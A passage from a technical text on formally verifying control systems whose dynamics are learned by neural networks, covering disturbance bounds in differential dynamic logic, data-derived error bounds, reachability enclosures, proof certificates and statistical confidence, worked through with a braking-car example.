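| 1 | 4 | 50 | 53.53 |
| 2 | 3 | 66.67 | 71.38 |
| 4 | 1 | 200 | 214.21 |

As ε approaches b, the distances grow without limit, and at ε = b the model includes a car whose brakes have no effect. With ε = 1 the extra distance is tolerable. If the brakes really deliver 5, a car that starts full braking 50 metres from the obstacle stops 10 metres early. From standstill, S_ε requires less than 3 centimetres of free road, so the car can then creep forward and still get close to the obstacle, though it loses time. A neural controller verified for the old envelope would have to be verified again for the new one.

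An engineer can reduce the braking distance the proof requires by letting ε depend on the state. Suppose the error is at most 1 at speeds above 15 metres per second and at most 0.2 at lower speeds. Braking from 20 to 15 then takes at most 21.9 metres and braking from 15 to rest at most 23.4, so 45.3 metres are enough. The invariant needs a separate formula for each speed range.

The bound also holds only in the region where it was established. If that region ends at 30 metres per second, we have to prove that the car never goes faster. Writing v ≤ 30 into the domain of the differential equation would repeat the cruise-control mistake, in which time in the model stopped at the speed limit. Instead, the controller should test that v + (A + ε)T ≤ 30 before accelerating. With ε = 1, it could choose to accelerate only at speeds up to 29.7 metres per second.

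### An unknown function in place of a disturbance

dL formulas may contain function symbols without a fixed meaning. The engineer can write v′ = a + f(x, v) and assume |f(x, v)| ≤ ε everywhere. A formula is valid only if it is true for every function that f could stand for, so a proof covers all errors of this size that depend on position and speed. It does not cover an error that also depends on the wind. To include every change over time, f could instead take a clock as its argument. That clock must not be the t of the car's program, which starts again in each cycle and would make the same error pattern repeat.

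Under the narrower assumption that the error depends only on position, a measurement at one place remains useful there and nearby. Feng and colleagues use this in their model of a train on a track of unknown slope. Its equation is v′ = a + f(x), where f is at most F everywhere and changes by at most k per metre. The global limit alone guarantees braking at B − F, as in the table above. But before each decision, the controller may also receive a better bound y on the slope at the train's current position. As the train moves, y has to grow to stay valid, so the model includes the equation y′ = kv.

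The invariant combines the two bounds. With B = 5 and F = 1, a train at 20 metres per second can stop within 50 metres. If y is 0.2 and k is 0.01 per metre, f can rise to at most 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7 over those 50 metres, which guarantees braking at 4.3 and reduces the stopping distance to 46.5 metres. A plain disturbance would not allow this step, because it could jump from 0.2 to 1 at once. Feng and colleagues therefore criticise bounded disturbance terms for expressing too little about what is unknown. Their approach is harder to automate, because the proof obligations for a model with unknown functions are no longer decidable in general, and some may need help from a person.

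### Bounds from data

So far ε has been a symbol or a number someone supplied. Deriving it from measurements requires an assumption about how the real system behaves between the measured points. The usual assumption is a Lipschitz constant, a number K such that moving a distance δ in the space of states and commands changes the acceleration by at most Kδ.

Let f be the true right-hand side and φ the learned one. For a point p that nobody has measured and the nearest measured point q, at most δ away, the triangle inequality gives

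```
|f(p) − φ(p)|  ≤  |f(p) − f(q)|  +  |f(q) − φ(q)|  +  |φ(q) − φ(p)|
               ≤      K_f·δ      +        α        +      K_φ·δ
```

Here α is the largest error at any measured point. If the two Lipschitz constants add up to 3, every point has a sample within 0.05, and α is 0.02, then the error is at most 3 · 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.17. If the gap ε₂ between network and command is at most 0.83, the total is at most 1 metre per second squared, the value used for the car.

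*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) uses this bound to prove that a system settles at an equilibrium. The method looks for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every motion. If the function falls at a rate of more than β under the learned equation, and β is larger than the error bound times the function's steepest slope, then it also falls under the true equation. In an experiment with a path-following wheeled vehicle, the constants were below 45 for the true system and 108 for the network, with δ = 0.0001 and α = 0.007, which gives an error bound of about 0.0223. Multiplied by a slope of 4.43, this comes to 0.099, just under the chosen β of 0.1.

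Spacing samples this closely takes a lot of data. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard test system with only two variables, Zhou and colleagues used 9 million samples from a square with sides of length 3. On a regular grid, that many samples would be 0.001 apart in each direction, and random samples leave larger gaps.

The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. If six variables each range over an interval of length 1, a grid with spacing 0.1 has 10⁶ points, and halving the spacing multiplies that by 64. Every state is within 0.05 of a grid point along each axis, but the Euclidean distance can be as large as 0.05·√6, or about 0.12, which is the distance from the centre of a six-dimensional cell to its corners. With constants for Euclidean distance, the bound of 0.17 becomes 0.39. *Data-Efficient System Identification via Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2024)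 includes this dimension factor in its version of the bound. It also adds a constant c for measurement error, because sensors do not measure acceleration exactly.

With a smaller Lipschitz constant, less data would be needed. *Planning with Learned Dynamics* (2020) uses the constant of the error f − φ instead of the sum of the constants of f and φ. If the network rises and falls where the true system does, their difference can be almost flat. With a constant of 0.2 for the difference, the bound in the example would be 0.03 instead of 0.17. But the method's guarantees are probabilistic and depend on not underestimating this constant.

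No finite set of measurements can prove a Lipschitz constant for the true system. Two nearby samples with very different accelerations can refute a proposed value, but a small patch of ice could lie between any two samples without affecting either. If the available braking jumps at the edge of the ice, no constant exists. The value has to come from knowledge of the physics, such as a construction standard that limits how quickly a track's slope may change. Zhou and colleagues assume that the constant is known, and in the vehicle experiment they computed it from the derivatives of the true equations, which would be impossible if the system were really unknown.

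The derivation does not require φ to be a network. For example, φ can be the simple equation v′ = a, with α as the largest difference between commanded and measured acceleration, which directly gives a bound for the dL proof. A network helps when a single simple equation used everywhere is too far from the data. A ReLU network consists of many simple equations, each valid in its own region, and their errors can be much smaller.

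### When the true equations are known

A learned equation can also be useful to someone who already has the true one. Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, in *Neural Abstractions*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2022, start from known equations that are too nonlinear for many verification tools. They train a ReLU network N to imitate the right-hand side f, then replace x′ = f(x) by

```
x′ = N(x) + d,     ‖d‖ ≤ ε
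```

The SMT solver dReal, which can handle exponential and trigonometric functions, establishes the bound by searching the region of interest for a state where ‖f(x) − N(x)‖ exceeds ε. If it finds one, training resumes with that state and others nearby added to the data. If it proves that none exists, the bound holds throughout the region. The solver works with f itself and covers the states between the samples, so the method needs no Lipschitz constant.

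Every motion of the true system is then also a motion of the new one. For any true motion x(t), let d = x′ − N(x). Since x′ = f(x), the bound gives ‖d‖ ≤ ε at every instant, which satisfies the new equation's only condition on d. A proof that the new system is safe therefore also applies to the true system for as long as the motion stays in the region. The converse fails because the new system may have an unsafe motion that the true one lacks. For example, the car with ε = 1 includes brakes weaker than the real ones.

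Because N is a ReLU network, the result is a hybrid system with a disturbance. It has a separate equation for each region of states, like the earlier program with its separate equations below and above 15 metres per second. The number of regions stays manageable in small cases. For example, a network with 26 units has 67 million possible on/off combinations, but it divided the states of a jet-engine model into 8 regions.

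Abate and colleagues passed these systems to SpaceEx, a tool that computes reachable sets for linear hybrid systems. They compared the results with Flow*, a mature tool that approximates nonlinear equations by polynomials of high degree. Flow* was faster on a steam governor and on the jet engine, where the neural method took about 165 times as long. On the other four models, only the neural method produced a proof. On one of these, Flow*'s error estimates grew too large before the end of the time horizon. Two others contain points where the right-hand side has no Lipschitz constant, and methods that rely on its derivatives fail there. All the systems were small, and all horizons lay between 1 and 2 time units.

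Checking the error took more time than any other step. A smaller ε also usually requires a larger network, which has more regions and so slows SpaceEx down. *On the Trade-off Between Efficiency and Precision of Neural Abstraction* (2023) studies this trade-off and treats both constructing the simpler model and computing its reachable states as central to the problem.

*Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics* (Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) made the error check much faster. The method divides the region into boxes and replaces f in each box with a linear function and a proved bound on how far f can differ from it. This leaves only linear formulas and a ReLU network, which Marabou can compare. If Marabou reports a violation, the method evaluates f at that point to check whether the violation is real. If it is, the search in that box ends. Otherwise, the method splits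 the box in two and tries again. It splits mainly along variables that make f nonlinear, so a system with seven variables doesn't necessarily need a fine grid in all seven dimensions.

| System | Variables | Units in the network | Time with linear models | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 3 layers of 64 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 10 and 16 | 4.35 s | 27.2 s |
| Jet engine | 2 | 3 layers of 64 | 19.3 s | over 1 hour |
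| Steam governor | 3 | 12 | 0.18 s | 39.4 s |
| Steam governor | 3 | 3 layers of 64 | 69.5 s | over 1 hour |
| Low-thrust spacecraft | 7 | 3 layers of 64 | 94.5 s | over 1 hour |

These times cover only the proof of the error bound. Someone still has to prove the resulting system safe.

In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues checked a network that predicts a sequence of 50 future states. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.045. The method still found 29 counterexamples with errors above the permitted 0.1, so a low average error on validation data does not establish the bound ε. The method also certified 99.03 percent of the input region, so an engineer could restrict the system to states where the bound holds.

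Their largest experiment is the one most like the car with a learned equation. A network with 4.2 million parameters learned the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaotic motion, from observed trajectories. A second network with about 67,000 parameters then learned to imitate the first, and the method proved that the two differ by at most 0.6. The proof took 89 hours and 3.5 million boxes on a desktop processor. It bounds the difference between two formulas, called ε₂ above, but not ε₁, the difference between the large network and the system that produced the trajectories.

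## Computing where a learned equation can lead

One can also keep the network, rather than replace it with a simpler equation, and compute the reachable set, which contains every state that the learned equation can lead to from a given set of starting states. Tools cannot compute this set exactly for most nonlinear equations, so they compute a larger set that contains it, called an enclosure. If the enclosure does not touch the obstacle, the car modeled by the learned equation cannot hit it from those starting states. If they do overlap, the result is inconclusive, because the car may be unable to reach the overlapping states.

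### One step of the computation

Suppose a network has learned how a car slows down under full braking:

```
v′ = N(v) = −5 − 0.2·max(0, v − 15)
```

This is the earlier model with a single ReLU unit and extra resistance above 15 metres per second. The car starts at a speed between 19 and 21, and we want to enclose its speed over the next 0.1 seconds.

1. Guess a range that the speed will not leave during the step, say 18 to 21.
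2. Bound the network over this range. The unit's output lies between 3 and 6, so N lies between −6.2 and −5.6.
3. Integrate. In 0.1 seconds the speed falls by at most 0.62, so it stays between 18.38 and 21, which is inside the guessed range.
4. Compute the range at the end of the step, 18.38 to 20.44, and start the next step from there.

The third step is sound, even though the bounds on N depend on the guess that they are used to confirm, because speed changes continuously. To leave the guessed range, the speed would first have to reach its edge, and until then the bounds on N hold and keep the speed above 18.38. If the result does not fit inside the guess, the algorithm widens the guess or shortens the step.

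The exact range of speeds after 0.1 seconds is 18.43 to 20.39. It has narrowed because faster cars brake harder, but the computed range has widened from 2 to 2.06. The calculation combined the slowest car with the strongest braking, which only the fastest car experiences. After half a second, the computed range would be at least 2.2 wide and the exact range 1.81.

### Zonotopes and Taylor models

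To avoid this loss, a tool has to store how the quantities in a set depend on each other. A **zonotope** does this with a centre c and a list of directions g₁, …, gₚ, called generators:

```
c + λ₁g₁ + … + λₚgₚ,      each λᵢ between −1 and 1
```

A car starts within 1 metre of zero at a speed between 19 and 21 metres per second. After coasting for one second, it is at x = 20 + λ₁ + λ₂ with speed v = 20 + λ₂, where λ₁ and λ₂ each range from −1 to 1. λ₂ appears in both expressions because a faster car travels farther. A plain box would lose this link and include a car at 22 metres with a speed of 19, which is impossible. A linear equation turns one zonotope into another exactly, but each new error adds generators, so tools occasionally merge some of them, which makes the set slightly larger.

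A **Taylor model** consists of a polynomial and an interval, called the remainder, that covers whatever the polynomial misses. For the braking car, let z between −1 and 1 be the difference between the starting speed and 20. Above 15 metres per second the network is the linear function −2 − 0.2v, which suggests the candidate

```
v(t)  =  20 + z − (6 + 0.2z)t  +  remainder,      remainder between −0.01 and 0.01
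```

To check the candidate, we substitute it into N and integrate. For t up to 0.1, the result differs from the polynomial by between −0.0002 and 0.0064. This difference fits inside the assumed remainder, so the candidate is valid. The final range of 18.42 to 20.39 is almost exactly the true one because z still links each starting speed to its own braking.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) uses this kind of check for neural ODEs. If the new remainder does not fit inside the old one, its tool, DiffReach, enlarges the old one and tries again. General Taylor models can contain very many polynomial terms, but DiffReach allows only linear terms and a limited choice of quadratic ones so that a graphics processor can handle many sets at once.

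Bounding the network is harder when a unit switches on or off inside the range. Between 14 and 16 metres per second, max(0, v − 15) bends at 15 but stays between the lines (v − 15)/2 and (v − 15)/2 + 1/2. The tool can use the lower line and add the gap to the remainder. In a network with several layers, the gaps from one layer enter the next and accumulate. Shen and Chou therefore use CROWN, which works backwards from the network's output and takes the later layers into account when it bounds each unit. It often gives much tighter bounds than working forwards, but needs moderately more computation.

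### Why the guarantees are short

Even a good enclosure can grow when the true reachable set does not. The states of the mass on a frictionless spring, with x′ = y and y′ = −x, rotate around the origin, so a square of starting states keeps its size. If a tool encloses the square in a new upright box after every eighth of a turn, the box becomes √2 times as wide each time, and 16 times as wide after a full turn. Shorter steps increase the growth, which approaches a factor of e^(2π), or about 535, per turn. A zonotope avoids this growth here because it can rotate with the states. For nonlinear equations, some growth remains because each step adds a remainder, but a better set representation or a smaller starting set can reduce it.

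The difference between the learned equation and the real system is a separate problem that no improvement to the enclosure can remove. Let d be the distance between a real trajectory and a learned one that start in the same state. It grows at a rate of at most ε because the equations differ, and at a further rate of at most L·d because the learned equation gives different values at the two places, where L is its Lipschitz constant. From d′ ≤ Ld + ε it follows that

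```
d(t)  ≤  (ε/L)·(e^(Lt) − 1)
```

as long as both trajectories stay where the bound ε holds. With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.03 after one second and 110 after five. The two equations x′ = 2x + 0.01 and y′ = 2y separate exactly this fast.

Training a more accurate model extends the prediction horizon surprisingly little. If predictions must be within 1 of the truth, these values allow a horizon of 2.65 seconds. Reducing the model's error to a tenth extends it only to 3.80 seconds.

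For many systems, the formula is far too pessimistic. A car with x′ = v and v′ = a has L = 1, so with ε = 1 the formula gives a bound of 147 on the distance after five seconds. The actual error is at most 5 metres per second in speed and 12.5 metres in position. It is therefore better to enclose the motions of v′ = N(v) + w, with the error inside the equation as before.

Shen and Chou instead represent uncertainty by a box around the current state. The box covers an error in measuring the initial state, but an error in the equation acts throughout the motion. Their planner computes a new plan at every step, which limits how long it relies on each prediction.

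A short horizon is enough for the braking car above, because even the fastest car stops after about 4.1 seconds, or 41 steps of the algorithm.

Separation also stops growing if the learned equation is **contracting**, meaning it brings neighbouring trajectories together. If the distance between them shrinks at a rate of at least k times its size, the inequality becomes d′ ≤ −kd + ε, and the error never exceeds ε/k. With k = 2 and ε = 0.01, the limit is 0.005. The car's learned speed is contracting above 15 metres per second, but its position is not, because two cars travelling at the same speed stay the same distance apart.

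### From one control cycle to an unlimited drive

With an invariant set, a tool can verify a system for unlimited time, even if the dynamics are not contracting. If every motion that starts in the set is back in it one control cycle later, the induction used for program loops shows that the motion is back in the set at the end of every cycle. The tool then has to compute an enclosure for only one cycle, but the enclosure must cover motions from every state in the set.

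*From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* turns this into a proof rule of dL. It requires a set S of states and a choice of commands such that

- every motion from S is in S again after one cycle,
- the system is safe at every moment in between,
- every command is one that the machine can carry out.

The system may leave S between two decisions, as long as it stays safe and returns to S by the next decision. Requiring it to stay in S at every instant would rule out some useful controllers.

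Confirming an invariant numerically requires that the system move inward from the invariant's edge. In the hand-written proof for the car, full braking leaves the safety margin exactly unchanged, so a car on the edge stays there, and an enclosure that is even slightly too large extends outside the invariant. One way to get inward motion is to assume weaker brakes in the invariant than the learned equation has.

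The pipeline's two examples have known equations with two state variables and a cycle of 0.1 time units. One is a 1-kilogram mass whose position and speed must both stay within 1 of zero, and the other is a model of a jet engine. A numerical tool found the invariant sets, and KeYmaera X's method supplied Taylor models with proved error bounds. The researchers checked the final containment by looking at a plot, although their rules allow a formal proof. The numerical tool also allowed for disturbances of up to 0.1 in the mass's motion, which can shift its position by about 0.01 in one cycle. The printed error bound is about 0.0000001, so the Taylor model apparently covers only the undisturbed motion.

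### How hard the general problem is

No algorithm can decide every question about what a learned equation can reach, even when the state has only a few dimensions. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove this for the question of whether any state in a starting region leads to a target region within a given number of steps. Their result applies to neural ODEs with five state variables and a piecewise affine, Lipschitz right-hand side that may change at every whole unit of time. Both regions are convex and lie in the unit cube. Splitting, a numerical scheme that applies parts of the equation one after another, computes the trajectory with a step size of 1.

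| Limit on the number of steps | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Written in unary, so that 1,000 takes 1,000 symbols | NP-complete |
| Written in binary, so that 1,000 takes ten digits | NEXP-complete |
| No limit | undecidable |

All known algorithms for NP-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case, while no polynomial-time algorithm can exist for a NEXP-complete problem. The first two rows concern the same question and differ only in how much a given number of steps adds to the length of the input.

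The proof builds a network that imitates a computer. One number stores the computer's memory, written in base 4 with only the digits 1 and 3, and the network multiplies this number by 4 to read the next digit. An extra variable detects starting states that do not encode a valid memory. Reaching the target then means that the computer's program halts, which no algorithm can decide for all programs.

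The multiplication by 4 makes the network so sensitive that an error grows about a trillionfold in 20 steps. Bournez and colleagues believe that the two harder cases disappear for networks that never increase distances, but have not proved it. It is also unknown whether the results hold for the exact solution of the equation rather than the numerical scheme, which uses a coarse step size of 1.

Bournez and colleagues suggest that these results explain why verification tools slow down so quickly on longer horizons. They concede that a worst-case analysis does not by itself explain how solvers behave on trained networks, and nobody would train a network to imitate a computer in this way. The theorem rules out a tool that always gives an answer, but a tool may still be able to prove that a particular braking car is safe.

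### Learned controllers and learned dynamics

Most tools for systems with neural networks handle learned controllers and known equations, so they need to bound the network's output only once per control cycle. Even this is difficult, as the cruise-control comparison showed.

*The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that computes forwards from the starting states and backwards from the obstacle and the goal, to shorten the horizon each computation has to cover. The set computed from the obstacle must contain every state from which some disturbance could cause a collision, but it may also contain safe states. The set computed from the goal must contain only states from which the system reaches the goal whatever the disturbance, and it may miss some of them. A whole drive is safe if its first half is collision-free and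 cannot reach any state that could lead to a collision in the second half. Akinwande and colleagues report a significant improvement over earlier backward methods on their benchmarks. The systems they study have known equations and move in discrete steps.

Computing which states lead to a given set is hard for a system with a controller because many states can lead to the same next state. It is easier for a neural ODE because one can change the sign of the right-hand side and run the forward algorithm, although reversing an equation that contracts sets of states makes it expand them.

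For learned dynamics, a tool has to bound the network again at every integration step. Shen and Chou tested DiffReach on a quadrotor and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object. Their tests included hardware experiments and evaluations with up to 72 dimensions, which is large for this kind of method but small compared with a model that predicts camera images. All the guarantees cover finite horizons. Two earlier tools use the same programming framework: immrax, which relies on conservative interval calculations like the one at the start of this section, and GoTube, which gives statistical guarantees.

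DiffReach's calculations are differentiable, so they can also be used in training to penalize large enclosures as well as prediction errors. This can avoid the cycle of training a model, failing to verify it and starting again. Penalizing large enclosures doesn't by itself reduce the model error ε, though, and a network whose predictions spread too little could be easy to enclose and still wrong about the machine.

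### Checking the result of a reachability tool

Reachability tools are large programs optimized for speed, and rounding errors or programming mistakes can make an enclosure too small. Proving such a tool correct takes a great deal of work. It is easier to have the tool output a certificate that a small, trusted program can check.

For zonotopes, much of the work lies in checking that one set is inside another. With ten to twenty generators, quantifier elimination is too slow. The pipeline described above uses a witness instead. To show that the zonotope with centre c and generator matrix G lies inside the one with centre b and generators H, one looks for a matrix Γ and a vector β with

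```
HΓ = G,      Hβ = b − c,      ‖(Γ, β)‖∞ ≤ 1
```

The last condition means that the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together sum to at most 1. Any point c + Gλ then equals b + H(Γλ − β), and all entries of Γλ − β lie between −1 and 1, so the point is in the second zonotope. For example, the range from 2 to 3 has centre 2.5 and generator 0.5, and the range from 0 to 4 has centre 2 and generator 2. The witness is Γ = 0.25 and β = −0.25.

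Finding Γ and β is a linear optimization problem, which ordinary software solves quickly but with rounding errors. The rule in dL therefore allows HΓ to differ slightly from G if the last condition holds by a large enough margin. KeYmaera X only has to multiply and compare known numbers.

Qian and Platzer (2026), in *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, do the same for complete Taylor-model computations. For a polynomial p and a remainder interval I, the claim they prove in dL has the form

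```
x₀ ∈ X ∧ x = x₀ ∧ t = 0   →   [x′ = f(x), t′ = 1 & t ≤ T]  x − p(x₀, t) ∈ I
```

The remainder check is normally justified by a fixed-point theorem about sets of functions, which is not among dL's axioms. Qian and Platzer replace the theorem with a simpler rule. If e > 0 at the start, and one can prove that e stays positive while assuming e ≥ 0, then e > 0 throughout. This is the argument used above for the braking car, which cannot leave a range without first reaching its edge. They prove that dL can derive every enclosure that passes the remainder check with some margin. They then join the steps by showing that each one starts with a set that contains the end of the previous one.

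They tested the idea on problems from ARCH-COMP, an annual competition for reachability tools. All of them have known polynomial equations and no networks. A checker written in the proof assistant Lean confirmed all eight certificates from a tool called Ariadne, including these:

| System | Variables | Time horizon | Steps | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 7 | 372 | 16 s |
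| Two coupled oscillators | 4 | 7 | 1,427 | 399 s |
| Laub–Loomis system, starting values within 0.01 | 7 | 20 | 217 | 31 s |
| Laub–Loomis system, starting values within 0.1 | 7 | 20 | 329 | 586 s |
| Robertson system, mildest version | 3 | 40 | 10,001 | 103 s |
| Robertson system, most extreme version | 3 | 40 | 134,888 | 1,833 s |

The checker rejected all nine certificates from two other tools, Flow* and JuliaReach. Eight failed the remainder check in the first step. An enclosure can still be correct when its certificate fails, but Qian and Platzer also found cases where the enclosures were wrong. For x′ = x² with starting values between 7/8 and 9/8, Flow* returned "SAFE" for a condition that one trajectory violates, and that trajectory lies outside the enclosure by about 0.00000013. In a similar example, JuliaReach's integration routine missed the exact value 8/7 by about 0.0000018.

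Errors of this size would not matter for a car whose model may be wrong by 1 metre per second squared. The failed checks are more worrying, because without a valid remainder the error on another problem has no guaranteed bound.

A second checker runs in KeYmaera X and relies only on KeYmaera X's small core and the arithmetic software behind it. It took 459 seconds to check the first 10 steps of the mildest Robertson problem, so all 10,001 would take over five days at that rate. The Lean checker is much faster because it runs as a compiled program, so users also have to trust Lean's compiler.

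Neither checker accepts a neural network directly. But a network with one hidden layer of tanh units can be rewritten with polynomials by adding one variable for each unit, as in the earlier example with a single tanh. A car with a 20-unit network would then have 22 variables, while the problems above have at most 7. ReLU networks would need a separate certificate for each region that the motion passes through, or a common line and remainder wherever a unit switches.

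### Networks with an invariant set built in

One can also restrict the network before training so that an invariant set is easy to find afterwards. Betteti, Lahijanian and Laurenti (2026), in *Safe-by-Design Learning via Energy-based Neural Networks*, use an equation from physics for this:

```
z′ = (J(z) − R(z))·∇H(z) + G(z)·u
```

H is a learned energy function and ∇H its gradient, the direction in which energy rises fastest. J, R and G are learned matrices, and u is an external input. The form of J ensures that it redirects the motion without changing the energy, and the form of R ensures that it can only remove energy. The energy therefore changes at the rate

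```
dH/dt  =  −∇Hᵀ R ∇H  +  ∇Hᵀ G u
```

The states around an energy minimum with energy below some level form a set that no motion can leave if, at every point on the set's edge, R removes at least as much energy as the input can add. Such sets are bounded because H grows like ½‖z‖² far from the origin. Near the origin, H can have several local minima. For an unforced pendulum, it could have one at each resting position.

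For example, with two variables, let H = ½‖z‖², let R remove energy equally in all directions with strength 0.5, and let u push in one direction with strength 1. On the circle of radius 2, R removes energy at a rate of 2, and u adds energy at a rate of at most 2|u|. If |u| never exceeds 1, all motions that start inside the circle therefore stay there.

The guarantee requires that R remove energy in the direction that leads out of the set, which the architecture does not ensure on its own. Ordinary friction would not be enough for a mass on a spring, because it acts only on the speed. Near a turning point the mass hardly moves, so friction removes almost no energy, and even a weak push can carry the mass across the edge.

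Computing exactly how large an input the set can tolerate requires finding a minimum over the set's whole edge, which may have a complicated shape. Testing many points on the edge gives an estimate but no proof. Betteti and colleagues derive lower bounds on the minimum from the steepness of H, the strength of R and the effect of the input at the edge.

The restriction reduces accuracy less than one might expect. For a simulated three-link pendulum, the prediction error was 0.014, compared with 0.051 for the best published model. On two standard tests with electrical and mechanical systems, the error was somewhat higher than the published best. The largest test used a small drone with 12 state variables. The models were trained on half-second flights and then predicted five seconds ahead. The error was 369 for the restricted model and 1,364 for an unrestricted one. In one flight, the unrestricted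 prediction left the certified region after about two seconds.

The restricted model's error was still about 30 times as large after five seconds as after half a second, so a prediction can stay inside the safe region but be far from the real drone. On a flight pattern absent from training, the restricted model was also less accurate over the first half second, although its error later stopped growing.

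Betteti and colleagues emphasize that the invariance concerns the learned equation. Their theorem can include a model error w with ‖w‖ ≤ ε, but this reduces the size of the inputs it can tolerate. In the example with the circle, the largest permitted input falls from 1 to 1 − ε. This requires a value for ε, which is even harder to obtain here than for the car. The variables z are internal to the model and need not correspond to anything a sensor measures, so one can't simply compare the learned rate of change with a measured one.

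## When the learned model is right only with some probability

An error bound ε derived from noisy measurements is usually uncertain. The deterministic Lipschitz bound required limits on the measurement error and on the steepness of the true equations. Statistical methods replace some of these requirements with probabilistic assumptions and give a bound that holds with a stated confidence, such as 99.9 percent.

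This confidence is different from randomness in the system itself. Suppose an engineer tests a car's brakes and concludes with 99.9 percent confidence that they deliver at least 4 metres per second squared. The dL proof covers every stop the car makes if this bound is correct, but any hard stop may end in a collision if it is not. The confidence describes the test. If many engineers each tested a car this way, on average at most one in a thousand would get a bound that is too optimistic. Suppose instead that the bound is correct, but each stop has a 0.1 percent chance of a gust too strong for the brakes. Every car then faces a new risk at every stop, and after a thousand independent stops about 63 percent of the cars have met such a gust.

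### Three ways to get a bound from data

**Sampling bounds.** An engineer compares the model with the real car in N randomly chosen states, and the error never exceeds ε. If it exceeded ε in a fraction p of all states, the chance of missing every one of them would be (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). With confidence 1 − δ, therefore,

```
p  ≤  ln(1/δ) / N
```

With 10,000 samples and δ = 0.001, p is at most 0.00069. This bound assumes that the samples are independent and that the car meets the same states in operation, equally often. A dL proof assumes that the error stays within ε at every moment, so a small p is not enough. In an hour with 36,000 decisions, the error could still exceed ε about 25 times on average.

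Sampling can also narrow the range of an unknown constant. If n measurements have independent errors between −1 and 1 with mean zero, Hoeffding's inequality implies that the error of the average measurement is at most √(2·ln(1/δ)/n) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 100 measurements and δ = 10⁻⁶, this bound is 0.53. Chebyshev's inequality, which uses only the variance, gives a bound of 57.7 for errors distributed uniformly over the same range, which is uninformative because no error can exceed 1.

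A **Gaussian process** models an unknown function, such as the extra acceleration f(x) from a road's slope at position x, as a random draw from a large family of functions. A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two positions are correlated. A common kernel is e^(−d²/(2ℓ²)) for positions d metres apart, where ℓ is the length scale. Each measurement narrows the range of plausible values of f nearby.

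The result depends heavily on the length scale ℓ. If f has a standard deviation of 0.5 before any measurement and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, one measurement reduces the standard deviation of f at that spot to about 0.1. Fifty metres away, it is 0.40 if ℓ is 50 metres but only 0.11 if ℓ is 500 metres, and one measurement is not enough to tell which length scale is right. This kernel also makes f smooth, so it excludes a sudden change at the edge of an ice patch. The guarantee assumes that the true function fits the kernel. A bound for the whole road also has to be wider than one for a single position.

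Feng and colleagues object that such assumptions are nearly impossible to validate experimentally. A construction standard can at least provide a Lipschitz constant for the slope of a track, but no such standard specifies a kernel.

**Conformal prediction** requires no assumption about the shape of the function or the noise. The engineer records the model's largest error on each of n test drives, sorts these errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ as the bound. The next drive must be exchangeable with the test drives, meaning that every order of the n + 1 drives is equally likely. Its error is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 errors, so it stays within the bound with probability at least 1 − δ. For δ = 0.001, the engineer needs at least 999 test drives, and with exactly 999 the bound is the largest error recorded.

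That probability is an average over all drives. If one drive in a thousand is on ice, the bound may fail on every icy drive and still meet its guarantee. Exchangeability also breaks when the engineer changes the controller, because the new one can take the car into states that the test drives rarely visited, as a verified controller would if it braked later than the old one.

### How confidence runs out

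Suppose a car makes a new estimate in every control cycle, and each estimate fails with probability 0.001. The probability that at least one of k estimates fails is at most 0.001·k, whether or not the failures are independent. After 1,000 cycles, or 100 seconds at ten cycles a second, this bound reaches 1 and no longer guarantees anything.

If the time horizon is known, one can divide the total allowed probability of error among the cycles. A total of 0.001 for an hour of 36,000 cycles leaves about 2.8 · 10⁻⁸ per cycle. If the measurement noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the margin for a single measurement grows from 3.09σ to about 5.4σ, which may be tolerable. With conformal prediction, the same per-cycle probability would require about 36 million test drives.

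For a drive of unlimited length, the failure probability allowed for each estimate must shrink over time, because a fixed one would eventually add up to more than δ. If estimate k may fail with probability at most δ/(k(k + 1)), these probabilities add up to δ over all k, because 1/(k(k + 1)) = 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the sum telescopes. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the estimates are then correct however long the drive lasts, which is called a time-uniform bound.

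When the unknown is a constant, such as the strength of the brakes during a trip, the estimates still improve, because averaging reduces the noise faster than the shrinking allowance widens the margin. For δ = 0.001, the margins are:

| Measurements averaged | Valid at this one moment | Valid at all moments at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.09σ | 3.29σ |
| 100 | 0.31σ | 0.52σ |
| 10,000 | 0.031σ | 0.067σ |

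The car can keep the tightest bound it has found so far, because all the bounds are correct at once. It can also stop measuring whenever the result looks good, although stopping this way would invalidate a bound meant for one fixed number of measurements.

Statisticians get tighter time-uniform bounds from a fact about fair games. A gambler who starts with one coin and cannot go into debt has at most a δ chance of ever owning 1/δ coins. To test a proposed value of the constant, statisticians set up bets that are fair if the value is correct, and rule the value out once a gambler starting with one coin would own 1/δ coins. The chance of ever ruling out the correct value is therefore at most δ.

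With time-uniform bounds, checking the same unknown repeatedly does not increase the probability of error, but the risk from a new random gust at each stop remains.

### Learning the brakes while driving

Feng and colleagues limit the loss of confidence in a different way. Confidence in their shield's guarantee falls only when the shield updates an estimate, and the dL proof covers all the time between updates.

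Take their train with v′ = θu + φ, whose proof leaves θ and φ open. The controller uses a lower bound θ₁ on θ, an upper bound θ₂ on θ, and an upper bound φ₂ on φ. If full braking is the command −B, the train slows down by at least θ₁B − φ₂, and the invariant is

```
θ₁B − φ₂ > 0   ∧   x + v² / (2(θ₁B − φ₂)) ≤ m
```

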